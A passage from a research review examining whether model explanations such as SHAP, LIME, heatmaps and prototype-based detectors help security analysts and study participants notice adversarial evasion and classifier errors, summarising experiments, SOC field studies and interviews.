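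Many of the attacks in Baniecki and Biecek's survey also differ from evasion because they aim to change the explanation without changing the prediction, for instance to make a biased model look fair to an auditor. Someone evading a detector needs to change the verdict and would like the explanation to look normal. A defence that keeps explanations steady when the verdict doesn't change may not help against evasion.

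In *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* (2021), Tang, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers so that the score stayed about the same when an input moved at right angles to the gradient, which is the direction in which the score changes fastest. The gradient then points the same way for similar inputs, so the explanation stays similar too. They tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with an attack that tried to hide the 50 most important pixels. At the strongest setting, the overlap between the most important pixels before and after the attack was 0.70, compared with 0.48 for an older defence. Accuracy was 87.0% at that setting and 88.4% at the mildest.

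Tang and colleagues note that a linear model would be perfectly stable. But the gradients of a linear detector, like the toy one, are the same for every file, so an analyst can't learn anything about a particular file from them. Stability is useful to an analyst only if the attributions still change when an attack changes the verdict. The training method may do more to prevent evasion than to expose it. Tang and colleagues found that it made adversarial training, in which a network learns from altered examples, more effective.

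### Detectors that explain themselves

All the explanations so far come from a separate program that analyses a finished detector, so an attacker may be able to deceive the two in different ways. A detector that produces its verdict and its explanation from the same calculation would partly remove this weakness. *Poster* (Bhusal, Alam and colleagues, 2024) recommends interpretable models for data with few features, such as Lasso regression, a linear model that sets many of its weights to zero. A linear model's weights are its explanation, but attackers can still evade the model, as the toy detector shows.

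A more elaborate design appeared in August 2026. Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*, present XSEC, a neural network that compares each input with typical patterns it learned in training, called prototypes. It has ten for each class. Each prototype comes with a mask that selects a small group of features, for example the numbers of links and images on a web page. XSEC measures how closely the selected features match the prototype and computes its verdict from these similarity scores alone. For the explanation, it takes the prototypes of the predicted class that match best and adds up their masks, weighted by similarity:

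$$w=\sum_{j\in I}s_j\,m_j$$

Here $s_j$ is the similarity to prototype $j$, $m_j$ is its mask, and $I$ is the set of best matches. The researchers found that three matches usually gave the best explanations.

XSEC averaged 97.33% accuracy across five security datasets, slightly lower than ordinary networks. This small loss could still mean much more work for a SOC. When detecting phishing sites, XSEC raised false alarms on 7.1% of legitimate pages, compared with 3.8% for a standard network. On PDF files, the rates were 0.7% and 0.1%.

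XSEC and integrated gradients give the same explanation every time for the same input. On the PDF data, two runs of SHAP shared only 17% of their top ten features on average, and two runs of LIME shared 12%. XSEC took about 3 seconds to explain the PDF test set, integrated gradients took 11, and SHAP took 402.

An explanation that accurately reflects the verdict can still seem irrelevant to an analyst. In the network intrusion data, XSEC relied heavily on the minimum time to live, a number that limits how many network hops a packet may make. Most normal connections had a minimum of 31, and attacks often had other values. Shreekumar and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern is specific to the dataset, since the number depends on the network path and the computer's settings.

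XSEC's explanations use only the prototypes of the predicted class, so a benign verdict comes only with reasons for "benign". An analyst looking for evasion couldn't see from them that a file also closely matched a malware prototype, although outweighed indicators are among the most useful things to look for. The similarity scores contain this information, so software could display it. The software could also warn the analyst when a file gets a benign verdict without matching any benign prototype well. Shreekumar and colleagues evaluated the explanations for accuracy, brevity, repeatability and speed, but good results on these measures don't show how well XSEC would resist an adaptive attacker.

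### Does a consistent explanation make an attack easier to see?

Some evidence suggests that having to keep explanations consistent makes attacks harder. In *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness via Machine-Checkable Concepts*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2020) gave image classifiers a second output that detects features shared by some classes but not others. A feature shared by cats and dogs but not zebras might be paws, for instance, although the software doesn't name it. If the classifier answers "cat", the software checks whether it also found the features that cats should have, and treats the answer as unreliable if too few match.

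On CIFAR-10, this check caught at least 98% of the altered pictures from three attacks and 41% from a fourth. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it caught about half. Some unaltered pictures also failed the check. Paid workers on a crowdsourcing site named the right class 83% of the time for these pictures and 91% of the time for unaltered pictures that passed, so a failed check can simply mean that the input is difficult.

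Nanda and colleagues then required the attack to pass the check, so that the shared features had to fit the wrong answer. The average change to a picture, measured as the distance between the original and altered pixels, grew from 0.31 to 5.31 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.26 to 3.16 for Fashion-MNIST. In a survey, people found these larger changes easier to see than those from an ordinary attack. The CIFAR-10 sizes varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 5.62. Since a distance can't be negative, many pictures must have needed much less than the average.

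This protection depends on someone looking at the picture. Nobody judges a program by looking at its bytes, and a malicious file can double in size without any user noticing. An attacker who modifies malware has to keep it working and can put only so much effort into the changes. Larger changes might break the program or trigger another detector, but adding harmless material often carries little risk of either.

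Attackers may also find it easier to produce an explanation that fits the wrong verdict for a file than for a picture. A picture of a car must still look like a car to people, so the evidence for the right answer has to stay visible. Malware only has to work, and if the attacker hides the indicators from the detector, as in Case 2, the explanation of the benign verdict contains nothing odd. Network attacks may be more constrained, because some of the features that reveal them are part of how they do harm. A flood of requests has to be large to overwhelm a server, and a port scan that is slow enough to look normal takes longer to finish.

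The result on pictures probably carries over best to phishing, where the victim does look at the page. To get past both the detector and a check on its explanation, an attacker might have to change a fake login page so much that it no longer resembles the real one. The victim could then see the change, even if no analyst saw the explanation.

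## Experiments on whether explanations show people that a model is wrong

Even if an attack leaves a trace in the attributions, a person has to notice it and overrule the detector. The experiments closest to this question used photographs, reviews, apartment prices and mazes instead of malware, and their participants were mostly online workers rather than security analysts.

Several of these experiments measure over-reliance, the share of a model's wrong answers that people accept. If a model gets ten answers wrong and someone accepts eight of them, over-reliance is 80%. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to give a computer's answer more weight than it deserves. A useful explanation should lower over-reliance without making people reject many right answers. Researchers can test this fairly only if a second group sees the same answers without explanations, preferably with the model's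 confidence scores, since software can show those without explanations.

### Pictures altered to fool a classifier

Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, altered photographs from 20 ImageNet classes so that a neural network mislabelled them. They showed each altered picture to five crowd workers, asked whether the network's label was relevant to it, and counted the label as accepted if at least four said yes. Workers accepted 22.01% of the wrong labels when they saw the whole picture, and 30.80% in a second round, when they saw only the eight regions that LIME ranked highest.

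Stock and Cisse present it as a benefit that the explanations made the network's answers seem more reasonable, but this is a drawback for someone trying to catch attacks. In one example, the network relabelled a jeep as an ambulance, and the explanation highlighted a red cross. Some of the accepted labels may have been fair, since photographs often contain several objects. Workers also accepted 58% of the same network's mistakes on unaltered pictures.

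The explanation also replaced the picture, so workers lost evidence that might have made them disagree with the model. Analysts are in a similar position if they see only a list of ten features and can't open the file.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 people whole photographs with a network's label and confidence score, and asked whether the label was right. The network had labelled a third of the photographs correctly and a third incorrectly, and an attack had altered the remaining third to make the network mislabel them. The researchers did not tell participants which photographs were altered. Some participants saw no explanation, some saw a heatmap, and some saw three similar training pictures from the class the network had chosen. One of the heatmaps came from a program that marks the most prominent object without using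 any information about the classifier.

| Shown with the label and confidence score | Correct judgements, ImageNet | Correct judgements, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Heatmap from Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Heatmap from extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

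On ImageNet, the heatmap that ignored the classifier did about as well as the two that explained it, so any benefit from heatmaps may have come from pointing at the object. When Nguyen and colleagues weighted the unaltered pictures to match how often each kind occurs in practice, one group of heatmap users reached 88.8% accuracy, compared with 84.8% for people who saw only confidence scores. On altered ImageNet pictures, heatmaps did as well as confidence scores alone or slightly better, and the three training pictures raised accuracy by about 4 points, to 75%.

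Dog breeds were harder because few participants knew them well. For these images, explanations tended to make people accept the wrong labels the attack caused. A heatmap covering a dog's body looks reasonable whatever the breed, and the similar pictures often showed a breed that looked almost the same. Analysts may have the same trouble with byte frequencies and other features they don't know well.

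The researchers repeated the ImageNet task with 11 machine learning experts. Those who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps rejected 32 of 46 wrong labels on altered pictures, and those who saw similar training pictures rejected 47 of 64. No experts worked without explanations, so it's unclear whether either kind helped them.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that standard automatic scores for heatmaps barely predicted how well people did with them, with correlations between −0.12 and 0.22. A detector whose explanations do well in automatic tests may therefore be no easier for analysts to check.

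### Guessing what the classifier will say

The most encouraging result comes from Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*. They showed 160 people photographs with two possible labels and asked which label a classifier had chosen. Some of the photographs were natural adversarial images, which are unaltered photographs that people find easy but a classifier confidently gets wrong. A quarter of the participants saw no explanation, and the others saw heatmaps, example pictures or both.

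The coefficients of the researchers' statistical model imply roughly these rates of correct guesses for a typical participant:

| Photograph | No explanation | Heatmaps | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural adversarial, classifier wrong | 26% | 49% | 35% |
| Ordinary, classifier wrong | 27% | 44% | 32% |
| Ordinary, classifier right | 97% | 95% | 88% |

Without explanations, people mostly assumed that the classifier would label images as they did. Heatmaps nearly doubled their success at predicting its labels for natural adversarial images, to 49%, but this is no better than choosing between the two labels at random. The heatmaps helped more on these images than on ordinary errors. Folke and colleagues suggest that the classifier tends to rely on strange features in natural adversarial images, and that the heatmaps reveal them. An analyst would want an explanation of an evasive file to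 do much the same, although no attacker had made these images.

Heatmaps also made people slightly worse at recognising when the classifier was right. At these rates, in a set of 10,000 photographs with 100 natural adversarial errors, people shown heatmaps would anticipate about 23 more of the errors than people without them, but would also wrongly expect errors on about 260 more of the photographs that the classifier got right. Ordinary mismatches cause the same problem in a SOC.

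### Explanations that make wrong answers more convincing

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had 1,626 people judge whether beer reviews were positive, judge whether book reviews were positive, or answer questions from a law school admission test. The models were about as accurate as people working alone, so following the model blindly was not a good strategy. One group saw the model's answer and confidence score, and others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in the review.

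On beer reviews, people working alone averaged 82% accuracy and the model scored 84%. People who saw the model's answers and confidence scores averaged 89%. Adding highlighted words as an explanation gave 88%, not a statistically significant difference. On both beer reviews and law questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the average combines two opposite effects.

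The book reviews were an exception, because explanations improved accuracy on them by 5% when the model was wrong. Most people found those mistakes easy to spot, and Bansal and colleagues think participants, who saw the right answer after every review, may have learned to rely on the model less. Analysts seldom get this feedback on benign verdicts, because a missed attack may stay hidden for months.

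One of the researchers chose the highlighted passages by hand for some participants to give them better explanations, but this did not significantly improve accuracy. In a pilot study, people who saw highlighted words both for and against the model's answer were less inclined to accept its mistakes than people who saw only the words for it, though the display helped them less when the model was right. This gives some support to showing analysts any signs of malice that were outweighed when a detector returns a benign verdict, but in the main study the two displays led to similar overall accuracy.

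Showing people more of the model can also distract them from the case they are judging. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people in four experiments to estimate apartment prices with help from a linear model. All participants saw the same predictions, but only some saw the model's weights. The critical test was an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom.

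In three of the four experiments, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who didn't. The test statistics imply a small to moderate difference of about 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations. Participants could easily have worked out the error from the weights, but few seem to have done so. In the first two experiments, people with no model priced a less extreme apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, more accurately than people who had the model's help, which is consistent with automation bias.

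Two changes removed the harm from showing the weights. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own prices before they saw the model. In the fourth, a red notice told some of them that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Similarly, a SOC could have analysts form a view of a file before they see the verdict, and use automatic tests to warn them of unusual inputs. However, the notices in the experiment appeared only on apartments that really were unusual. Automatic tests also raise false alarms, so analysts might learn to ignore the warnings.

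### Cues that people did not know to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal that a model has learned a false cue. They planted cues in the training data, such as a striped pattern that appeared only with one class. They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one group that the model might rely on false cues and did not tell the other. These are the median ratings of the faulty model:

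| Explanation | Not told about false cues | Told about false cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |

Among people who did not know about the cues, explanations lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. That much doubt might be enough to make an analyst look at a file again, but not to overturn a verdict. Only concept scores brought the rating below the middle, and only for people who knew about possible cues. These scores measure how much a model depends on a concept that the user names in advance, so they are more useful for catching a known evasion trick than a new one.

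Adebayo and colleagues also tested the heatmaps without human participants. In one test, models estimated bone age from X-rays, some of which carried a hospital tag. The researchers compared integrated-gradients heatmaps with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity was 0.67 for a model that relied on the tag and 0.46 for one that didn't. So the heatmaps highlighted the tag even when the model ignored it, much as explanations in malware detection can highlight a feature the detector doesn't use. Someone who saw only the heatmaps from the model that ignored the tag might report a fault that did not exist.

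Researchers have not settled whether explanations show people that a model is wrong. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanation methods on unknown false cues, and argues that some of the methods may be effective.

### When checking is easier than doing the task

Much of the apparent conflict between these results may come from how hard the explanations are to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the risk of accepting it. An explanation should reduce over-reliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

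In five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was wrong 20% of the time. In some conditions the AI also highlighted its path to the exit, and whenever its suggestion was wrong, that path went through a wall.

The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares (the coefficient for the difference was 1.74, with a 95% interval from 0.89 to 2.76). It made no clear difference in medium mazes or in small ones, where the coefficient was 0.16 and the interval included zero. Tracing a path through a large maze is much easier than finding one, but a small maze is easy to solve without the highlighted path.

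The form of the explanation also affected the results. Participants who got the same path as written directions ("left, up, right") did no better than with the suggestion alone. Over-reliance fell to zero when the software coloured the path blue after it crossed a wall, although only 15 people saw that version. Over-reliance was also lower when the bonus for each correct answer was 50 cents rather than one cent.

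A simple inequality captures most of this. Let $p$ be the chance that the model is wrong, $L$ the loss from accepting a wrong answer, $c_t$ the effort of doing the task alone, and $c_e$ the effort of checking the answer with the explanation. Accepting an answer unchecked costs $pL$ on average. If checking always reveals an error, and correcting it takes little extra effort, then an explanation should change people's behaviour when

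$$c_e < pL < c_t$$

In a larger maze, people accept the model's answer when it comes without an explanation, because solving the maze themselves takes more effort than the risk of a wrong answer justifies. An explanation that is easy to check makes checking worth the effort. In a small maze, solving takes so little effort that people do it themselves even without an explanation. Written directions take too much effort to check, so they don't have the same benefit. A larger bonus gives people more reason to check, because they lose more if they accept a wrong answer.

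The same idea may explain a broader pattern. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) lists 29 results from earlier studies and classifies them by whether the explanation let people verify the answer. In the five cases where it did, people with the model did better than either people or the model alone. In the other 24, there was no such improvement, or the explanations didn't clearly contribute to it. None of the five successes used feature attributions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already known. But the maze studies directly varied how hard the answer was to check, and they found the same thing.

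The condition also fits most of the other experiments in this section. People can quickly compare a photograph of a bird with three pictures of the species the network named. The comparison is slower for photographs of dogs when the two candidate breeds look similar. Highlighted words in a beer review don't save much effort, because people still have to read the rest to know whether the reviewer liked the beer.

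### Why trust is the wrong measure

Some studies ask people what they think of an explanation instead of testing what they do with it. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate 60 heatmaps each. The heatmaps came from three neural networks. The first had ordinary training, the second had adversarial training (training on altered pictures), and the third combined adversarial training with a step that smooths the network's internal signals.

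| Network | Trust in the classification (1 to 5) | Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.02 | 90.9% | 4.8% |
| Adversarial training | 3.08 | 80.5% | 54.3% |
| Adversarial training with smoothing | 3.14 | 80.8% | 53.9% |

The students had more trust in the two networks that made about twice as many mistakes on unaltered pictures. Those networks were much harder to fool, so the extra trust might be justified under attack. But the students were rating how the heatmaps looked and did not have to find any errors.

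An explanation that exposes errors should raise people's trust in a model's right answers and lower their trust in its wrong ones. If people rate their trust at 5 whenever the model is right and 1 whenever it is wrong, and the model is wrong half the time, the average rating is 3. An explanation that always gets a 4 would have a higher average, even though it would never help people notice a mistake. To measure whether explanations help people notice errors, researchers have to include wrong answers and compare how people respond to right and wrong ones.

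People may also find explanations helpful even when their decisions don't improve. In Bansal and colleagues' beer task, 70% of people who saw the best-liked explanations said the AI's assistance was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only confidence scores, but the explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy. Analysts' praise for an explanation display is therefore weak evidence that it will help them catch evasive files.

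### From photographs to files

Nobody can tell at a glance that a program is harmless, the way most people can tell that a picture shows a jeep. A list of attributions is more like the written directions than the highlighted path, because the analyst has to connect each feature to something in the file before judging it. Explanations that point to whole functions, as FINER's do, are easier to check.

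Explanations are more useful for checking malicious verdicts than benign ones. Fok and Weld note that a valid path through a maze proves that there is a way out, but an invalid path doesn't prove that there is none. Similarly, one harmful function can show that a program is malicious, but no single harmless function can show that it is safe.

Missed attacks are also much rarer than the errors in these experiments. The models were wrong on 16% of the reviews, 20% of the mazes and about two thirds of the photographs in the studies by Folke and Nguyen and their colleagues. With one missed attack in 1,800 benign verdicts, as estimated above for the EMBER2024 detector, $pL$ would be about 17 minutes per verdict even if each missed attack caused a loss equal to 500 hours of work. A check that found half of the missed attacks would be worth about 8 minutes per verdict. Analysts may also check less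 than their employers would want, because they have to find the time for the check while the organisation bears most of the loss.

Finally, in security, attackers choose which errors the model makes. In *Overcoming Adversarial Attacks for Human-in-the-Loop Applications*, a position paper funded by the US Air Force Research Laboratory, McCoppin, Kennedy and colleagues (2023) point out that people generally can't see that an image has been altered, so they depend on explanation maps, which attackers can also distort. They propose comparing these maps with models of where a person would look, but had not yet tested whether this helps.

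In the mazes, every wrong answer came with a path through a wall, so a careful person could always find the mistake. An attacker would try to avoid leaving such a sign. With a copy of the detector and its explanation software, the attacker could make many versions of a malicious file and send only the one whose explanation looks most ordinary. Even if analysts could spot most errors in a random sample, they might miss the file the attacker picked.

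## What security analysts do with explanations at work

Analysts at work may never look at an explanation, because they have a queue of alerts and several other tools open. Participants in an experiment look at one because the researchers put it in front of them.

### An explanation tool in a working SOC

In *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, added SHAP explanations to a detector that a team of 11 analysts already used, and recorded how often the analysts looked at them. The detector labelled PDFs and files containing macros (small embedded programs) as malicious, benign or uncertain. For each file, a chart showed the ten most influential features, with red bars pointing right for "malicious" and green bars pointing left for "benign".

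Software logged every click and cursor movement in the tool, and the team's incident tracking system already recorded who viewed each alert and what happened to it. The researchers collected data for 36 days before analysts got the new tool, when they had an older, less convenient version of the explanations, and for 43 days afterwards. The logs covered 2,834 alerts, and the study concentrates on the 17 that analysts promoted to "events" that needed a closer look.

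| | Before the new tool | After |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 9 | 8 |
| Events in which someone opened the explanation | 2 | 2 |
| Average time those events stayed open | 85 minutes | 724 minutes |

The difference in time means little, because one of the two later events stayed open for about a day. Nyre-Yu and colleagues also report that the explanations didn't improve the accuracy of analysts' decisions. That finding is weaker than the finding that analysts made little use of the explanations, because the published figures show whether analysts agreed with the detector, not whether they were right, and analysts opened an explanation in only four events.

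The individual events are more informative about evasion than the averages. Eleven of the 17 had a benign verdict. This SOC ran several detection systems with overlapping criteria, so a file that one system passed could still come up for review. Analysts opened the explanation for two of the eleven and disagreed with the detector about only one. They viewed that disputed event more than any other, and it was still under investigation when the researchers compiled their data, but nobody had opened its explanation. The researchers do not identify any of the files as evasive, but explanations are supposed to help analysts who doubt a benign verdict.

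### Why the analysts ignored it

Some of the analysts' reasons for not using the tool were practical. The detector's verdict appeared in the incident tracking system, where they did most of their work, but the explanation was in a collapsible menu in a separate program. Some analysts missed the researchers' day of training and later gave that as their reason. All 11 analysts received a questionnaire about trust, and only one answered it.

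A better location might have solved part of this. But Nyre-Yu and colleagues think they were wrong in their basic assumption that understanding the detector helps an analyst decide what to do with an alert. The analysts had to find out whether a file was dangerous, and other methods, such as looking at the file itself, were quicker than studying the reasoning of one detector among several that often contradicted one another. The researchers add that following the same manual steps for every file, whichever system raised the alert, may keep analysts consistent and protect them from bias.

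The analysts also seemed to trust the detector already. They agreed with it in 15 of the 16 events for which it gave a definite verdict, which could mean that they relied on it too much or that the detector was good. In an earlier experiment with a broader group, some of the same researchers had found that participants often followed the model regardless of what the explanation contained. Listing more or fewer features made no significant difference.

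### The people who maintain the detector

Nyre-Yu and colleagues also interviewed three people who help maintain the detector, and the tool did interest them. These maintainers look for wrong verdicts and borderline cases, work out whether each file is malicious, and decide whether to add it to the training data. So they have a reason to ask why the detector passed a particular file. They also know what the detector's features mean, while an analyst might not know what "pdf text keyword view" measures.

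The maintainers wanted more than a chart of ten features. All three missed a figure for the detector's confidence. The interviews also produced requests for:

- the total weight of the evidence on each side
- the full list of features
- the usual range of each feature's values
- similar files for comparison
- the part of the file that produced each feature

Several of these would help with evasion too, especially the totals and the usual ranges.

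Relying on maintainers has a weakness, though. The main maintainer trusted the analysts' decisions more than the model's, but the analysts tended to agree with the model. If a maintainer settles a doubtful case by checking the decision of an analyst who followed the detector, a missed attack could enter the training data as a benign example.

### Right decisions without reasons

An analyst can notice a mismatch only if they know what good reasons for the verdict would be. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested for this knowledge in a working SOC in German-speaking Europe.

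Twelve full-time analysts each judged six cases taken from their own SOC's past alarms. They had their usual tools and 30 minutes. For each case, they decided whether the alarm pointed to a real security problem and wrote down why. They were right in 60 of the 72 decisions (83%). Three reviewers then assessed the reasons, checking whether the analyst understood the cause of the alarm or had written something a colleague could use. Of the 57 reasons given for right decisions, 22 (39%) passed. Analysts therefore got both the decision and the reason right in 31% of all 72 decisions.

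The gap between judging an alarm correctly and explaining it was widest for a false alarm about traffic from software developers' machines. Eleven analysts recognised it as harmless, but only one correctly explained that a firewall rule written for developers had triggered it. Some of the others confirmed that the traffic had just felt normal. The easiest case was a set of alarms caused by the company's own vulnerability scanner. All 12 analysts got it right and most could explain it, because the asset database identified the scanner.

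Suppose a detector had labelled the developers' traffic benign and listed the firewall rule as its main reason. Ten of the 11 analysts who also judged the traffic benign had not given that reason, so they might have learned something from the explanation or thought it odd. If the detector had instead listed a wrong but plausible feature, they would have had nothing definite to compare it with.

However, recognising a bad reason is easier than writing a good one. An analyst who can't say why some traffic is harmless may still know that the number of fonts in a document is irrelevant. Analysts also had only about five minutes per case, and the reviewers rejected answers that just repeated the alarm's name or said that everything was normal. Moosmann and colleagues accept that some analysts may have known the reason but expressed it badly, so 39% is probably an underestimate of what they knew.

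Experience and self-confidence did not reliably predict who gave good reasons. Someone with more than ten years in IT gave one of the weakest sets of answers. The three best performers compared several fields in the logs and checked them against the asset database. A SOC choosing people to review explanations may therefore do better to consider how they work than how senior they are.

The alarms in this exercise came from fixed rules, not a machine-learned detector, and the analysts saw no attributions. Moosmann and colleagues do not describe any of the cases as evasive. Deciding by feel would probably be riskier with evasive inputs, especially if the attacker had hidden the indicators that normally make an analyst uneasy. The researchers searched 257 documents for earlier work and found only one peer-reviewed study that had asked SOC staff to judge alerts and justify their decisions, and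 it had four participants.

### How practitioners react to a strange feature

An explanation can expose an attack only if the analyst treats a strange feature as a warning. In interviews, practitioners often reacted differently.

In *Towards XAI in the SOC*, Eriksson and Grov interviewed ten people who worked in or supported one SOC. They showed participants a port scan alert from a hand-written signature, which triggers when one address sends more than 50 packets in a second. Participants also saw a similar alert from a neural network, first without an explanation and then with the top three features from LIME and from SHAP. The SHAP features were an unusual protocol value, the packets' time to live and a TCP window size of zero.

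The participants welcomed these features as new insight and did not find them suspicious. One said that SHAP and LIME showed features "I never would have thought of checking" and that this sped up the work. This can be sensible, since detectors do use good evidence that people overlook. But time to live was also the feature that Shreekumar and colleagues, the designers of XSEC, traced to peculiarities of their dataset. An analyst who adopts such a feature as an indicator may be learning an artefact of the dataset.

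The port scan involved no attempt at evasion. Participants generally found the signature alert detailed and easy to understand, and thought the neural network's alerts required more knowledge. They didn't think either type was faster to analyze. Many wanted to know more about how the model worked in general, a technical detail Eriksson and Grov had expected to hide from them.

The four experts interviewed by Bhusal and colleagues reacted differently to surprising explanations. The PDF malware expert was intrigued to see a feature of the author field on SHAP's list and asked for examples where that feature had helped. An expert on system logs looked at ten log messages that a neural network had found abnormal. Three of seven explanation methods gave most weight to the first message, a note that a server was receiving data. The expert was surprised and would have chosen a different message,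 but doubted the explanations rather than suspecting an attack. The expert could not tell which method to use without knowing each method's confidence.

The other two experts disagreed about whether the heatmaps of an attacked picture looked different from those of the original. They are the only people in this section's studies who saw explanations of an attacked input. Unlike an analyst, though, they had the original for comparison and no verdict to accept or reject. Both criticized the heatmaps, and one said that they "need to be validated" before anyone used them to make decisions. When the researchers showed them the difference in the spread of attributions, one warned that an attacker could adapt to it. Both asked whether the difference appeared for every kind of picture and every explanation method, and it did not.

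Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners, including analysts, engineers, developers and managers, for *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*. Fifteen thought that highlighting important features would help, although only three had used a tool that did so. Some described experts comparing the model's reasons with their own, which is the comparison that catching evasion depends on. But they expected a difference to mean that the model had learned the wrong features, or that they had something to learn themselves. One engineer worried that a wrong explanation could persuade an analyst to dismiss a real attack as a false alarm.

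Evasion was not a priority for most of the 18 participants. Only four named resistance to attacks as an important factor in choosing a tool. Participants said they would abandon a tool that raised too many false alarms, but not one that missed attacks, partly because they expected other tools to catch what it missed. Benign verdicts are therefore likely to get less scrutiny than malicious ones, even from people who like explanations. The interviewers did not ask participants to judge any inputs, evasive or not.

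One engineer's comment suggests a more practical way to find missed attacks. If a tool flagged some network traffic and also showed that it had let similar traffic through earlier, the engineer would investigate both. This gives the analyst a reason to reopen an earlier benign verdict without having to judge whether a feature is odd. It only works if the detector catches one of the attacker's attempts.

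### What analysts ask for

Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much to Trust?*, surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24, nine of whom handled the initial sorting of alerts. Participants said they were willing to accept results from a less accurate system if its explanations seemed relevant and came with evidence. The researchers did not describe a test with evasive inputs, but an attacker could exploit this attitude by making the explanation of a wrong verdict look reasonable.

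When they first looked at an alert, the interviewees wanted known indicators and clear next steps. One said that going into the algorithm's reasoning "slows me down". They rarely mentioned using detailed feature charts in real time, which fits what happened at Sandia. They valued context, such as a link to an earlier phishing campaign or the importance of the machine involved.

Rastogi and colleagues propose software that adapts to the reader. An analyst sorting alerts would get a short summary and a recommended action, while threat hunters could open attributions and other details of the model. The analyst, who closes most of the alerts, would not normally see an attribution. That may not matter much for noticing evasion, because threat hunters are more likely to look at files with benign verdicts.

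### Trials in which explanations helped

The most favourable result comes from Poinkar and Kazi's *An Explainable AI-Based Alert Triage Framework for Security Operations Centres* (2026). They built ExTriage, which classifies network alerts and explains each label with SHAP and a counterfactual, a sentence describing a change to the alert that would have changed its label. Twenty-four professional analysts from finance, healthcare and government judged 30 alerts in each of three conditions, split equally among real attacks, false alarms and borderline cases.

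| Shown to the analyst | Average time per alert |
|---|---|
| Label | 47.3 seconds |
| Label and SHAP | 15.4 seconds |
| Label, SHAP and counterfactual | 8.2 seconds |

Analysts were also significantly more accurate with either kind of explanation than with the label alone. Adding the counterfactual to SHAP raised accuracy by 7.3 percentage points and brought the analysts' confidence closer to how often they were right. Experienced and inexperienced analysts benefited about equally.

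These effects are large, and the basic design is good, with working analysts and a condition without explanations. The result doesn't contradict the Sandia result, because ExTriage's analysts had the explanations in front of them, while analysts in the Sandia study had to open them.

The report of the trial omits important details, though. Every analyst worked in all three conditions, but Poinkar and Kazi don't give the order. If the label-only alerts always came first, practice could account for some of the improvement. They also don't report the accuracy for each condition or whether they rotated the alerts between conditions. The referencing is careless in places. For example, they compare their results with a figure from "Veerasamy et al.", but the reference is to an article about companies adopting generative AI.

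Analysts may have been faster because they found the decisive evidence sooner or because they accepted the label more quickly. Analysts using ExTriage scored 96.0% on F1, which combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of attacks that were caught. The classifier scored 97.9% on its own test data. If the two sets of alerts were similar, analysts who accepted every label would have done about as well as those who thought about each one. Separate results for the alerts the classifier got wrong would settle the question, but the paper does not report them.

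Poinkar and Kazi also altered 500 alerts to try to fool the classifier, and 23 of them did. In 19 of the 23, the SHAP ranking of features changed substantially, which they suggest could serve as a second warning for analysts. However, an analyst would need the unaltered alert to see that change. Poinkar and Kazi do not report showing the evasive alerts to the 24 professional analysts in their project.

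*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four ways of explaining an AI system's recommendation. The participants, 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security, each judged four simulated alerts with each type of explanation. Rajhans varied the order to cancel out practice effects.

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Time per alert | Mental workload (0 to 100) |
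|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 37.5 |
| Short written reason | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 42.1 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 58.3 |
| Confidence display with optional reason | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 49.6 |

Each accuracy figure rests on only 96 decisions. Every condition included some form of explanation, and none used a list of attributions, so the study can't show whether attributions help. It also doesn't describe any of the alerts as evasive. Inexperienced participants sometimes accepted the written reasons uncritically.

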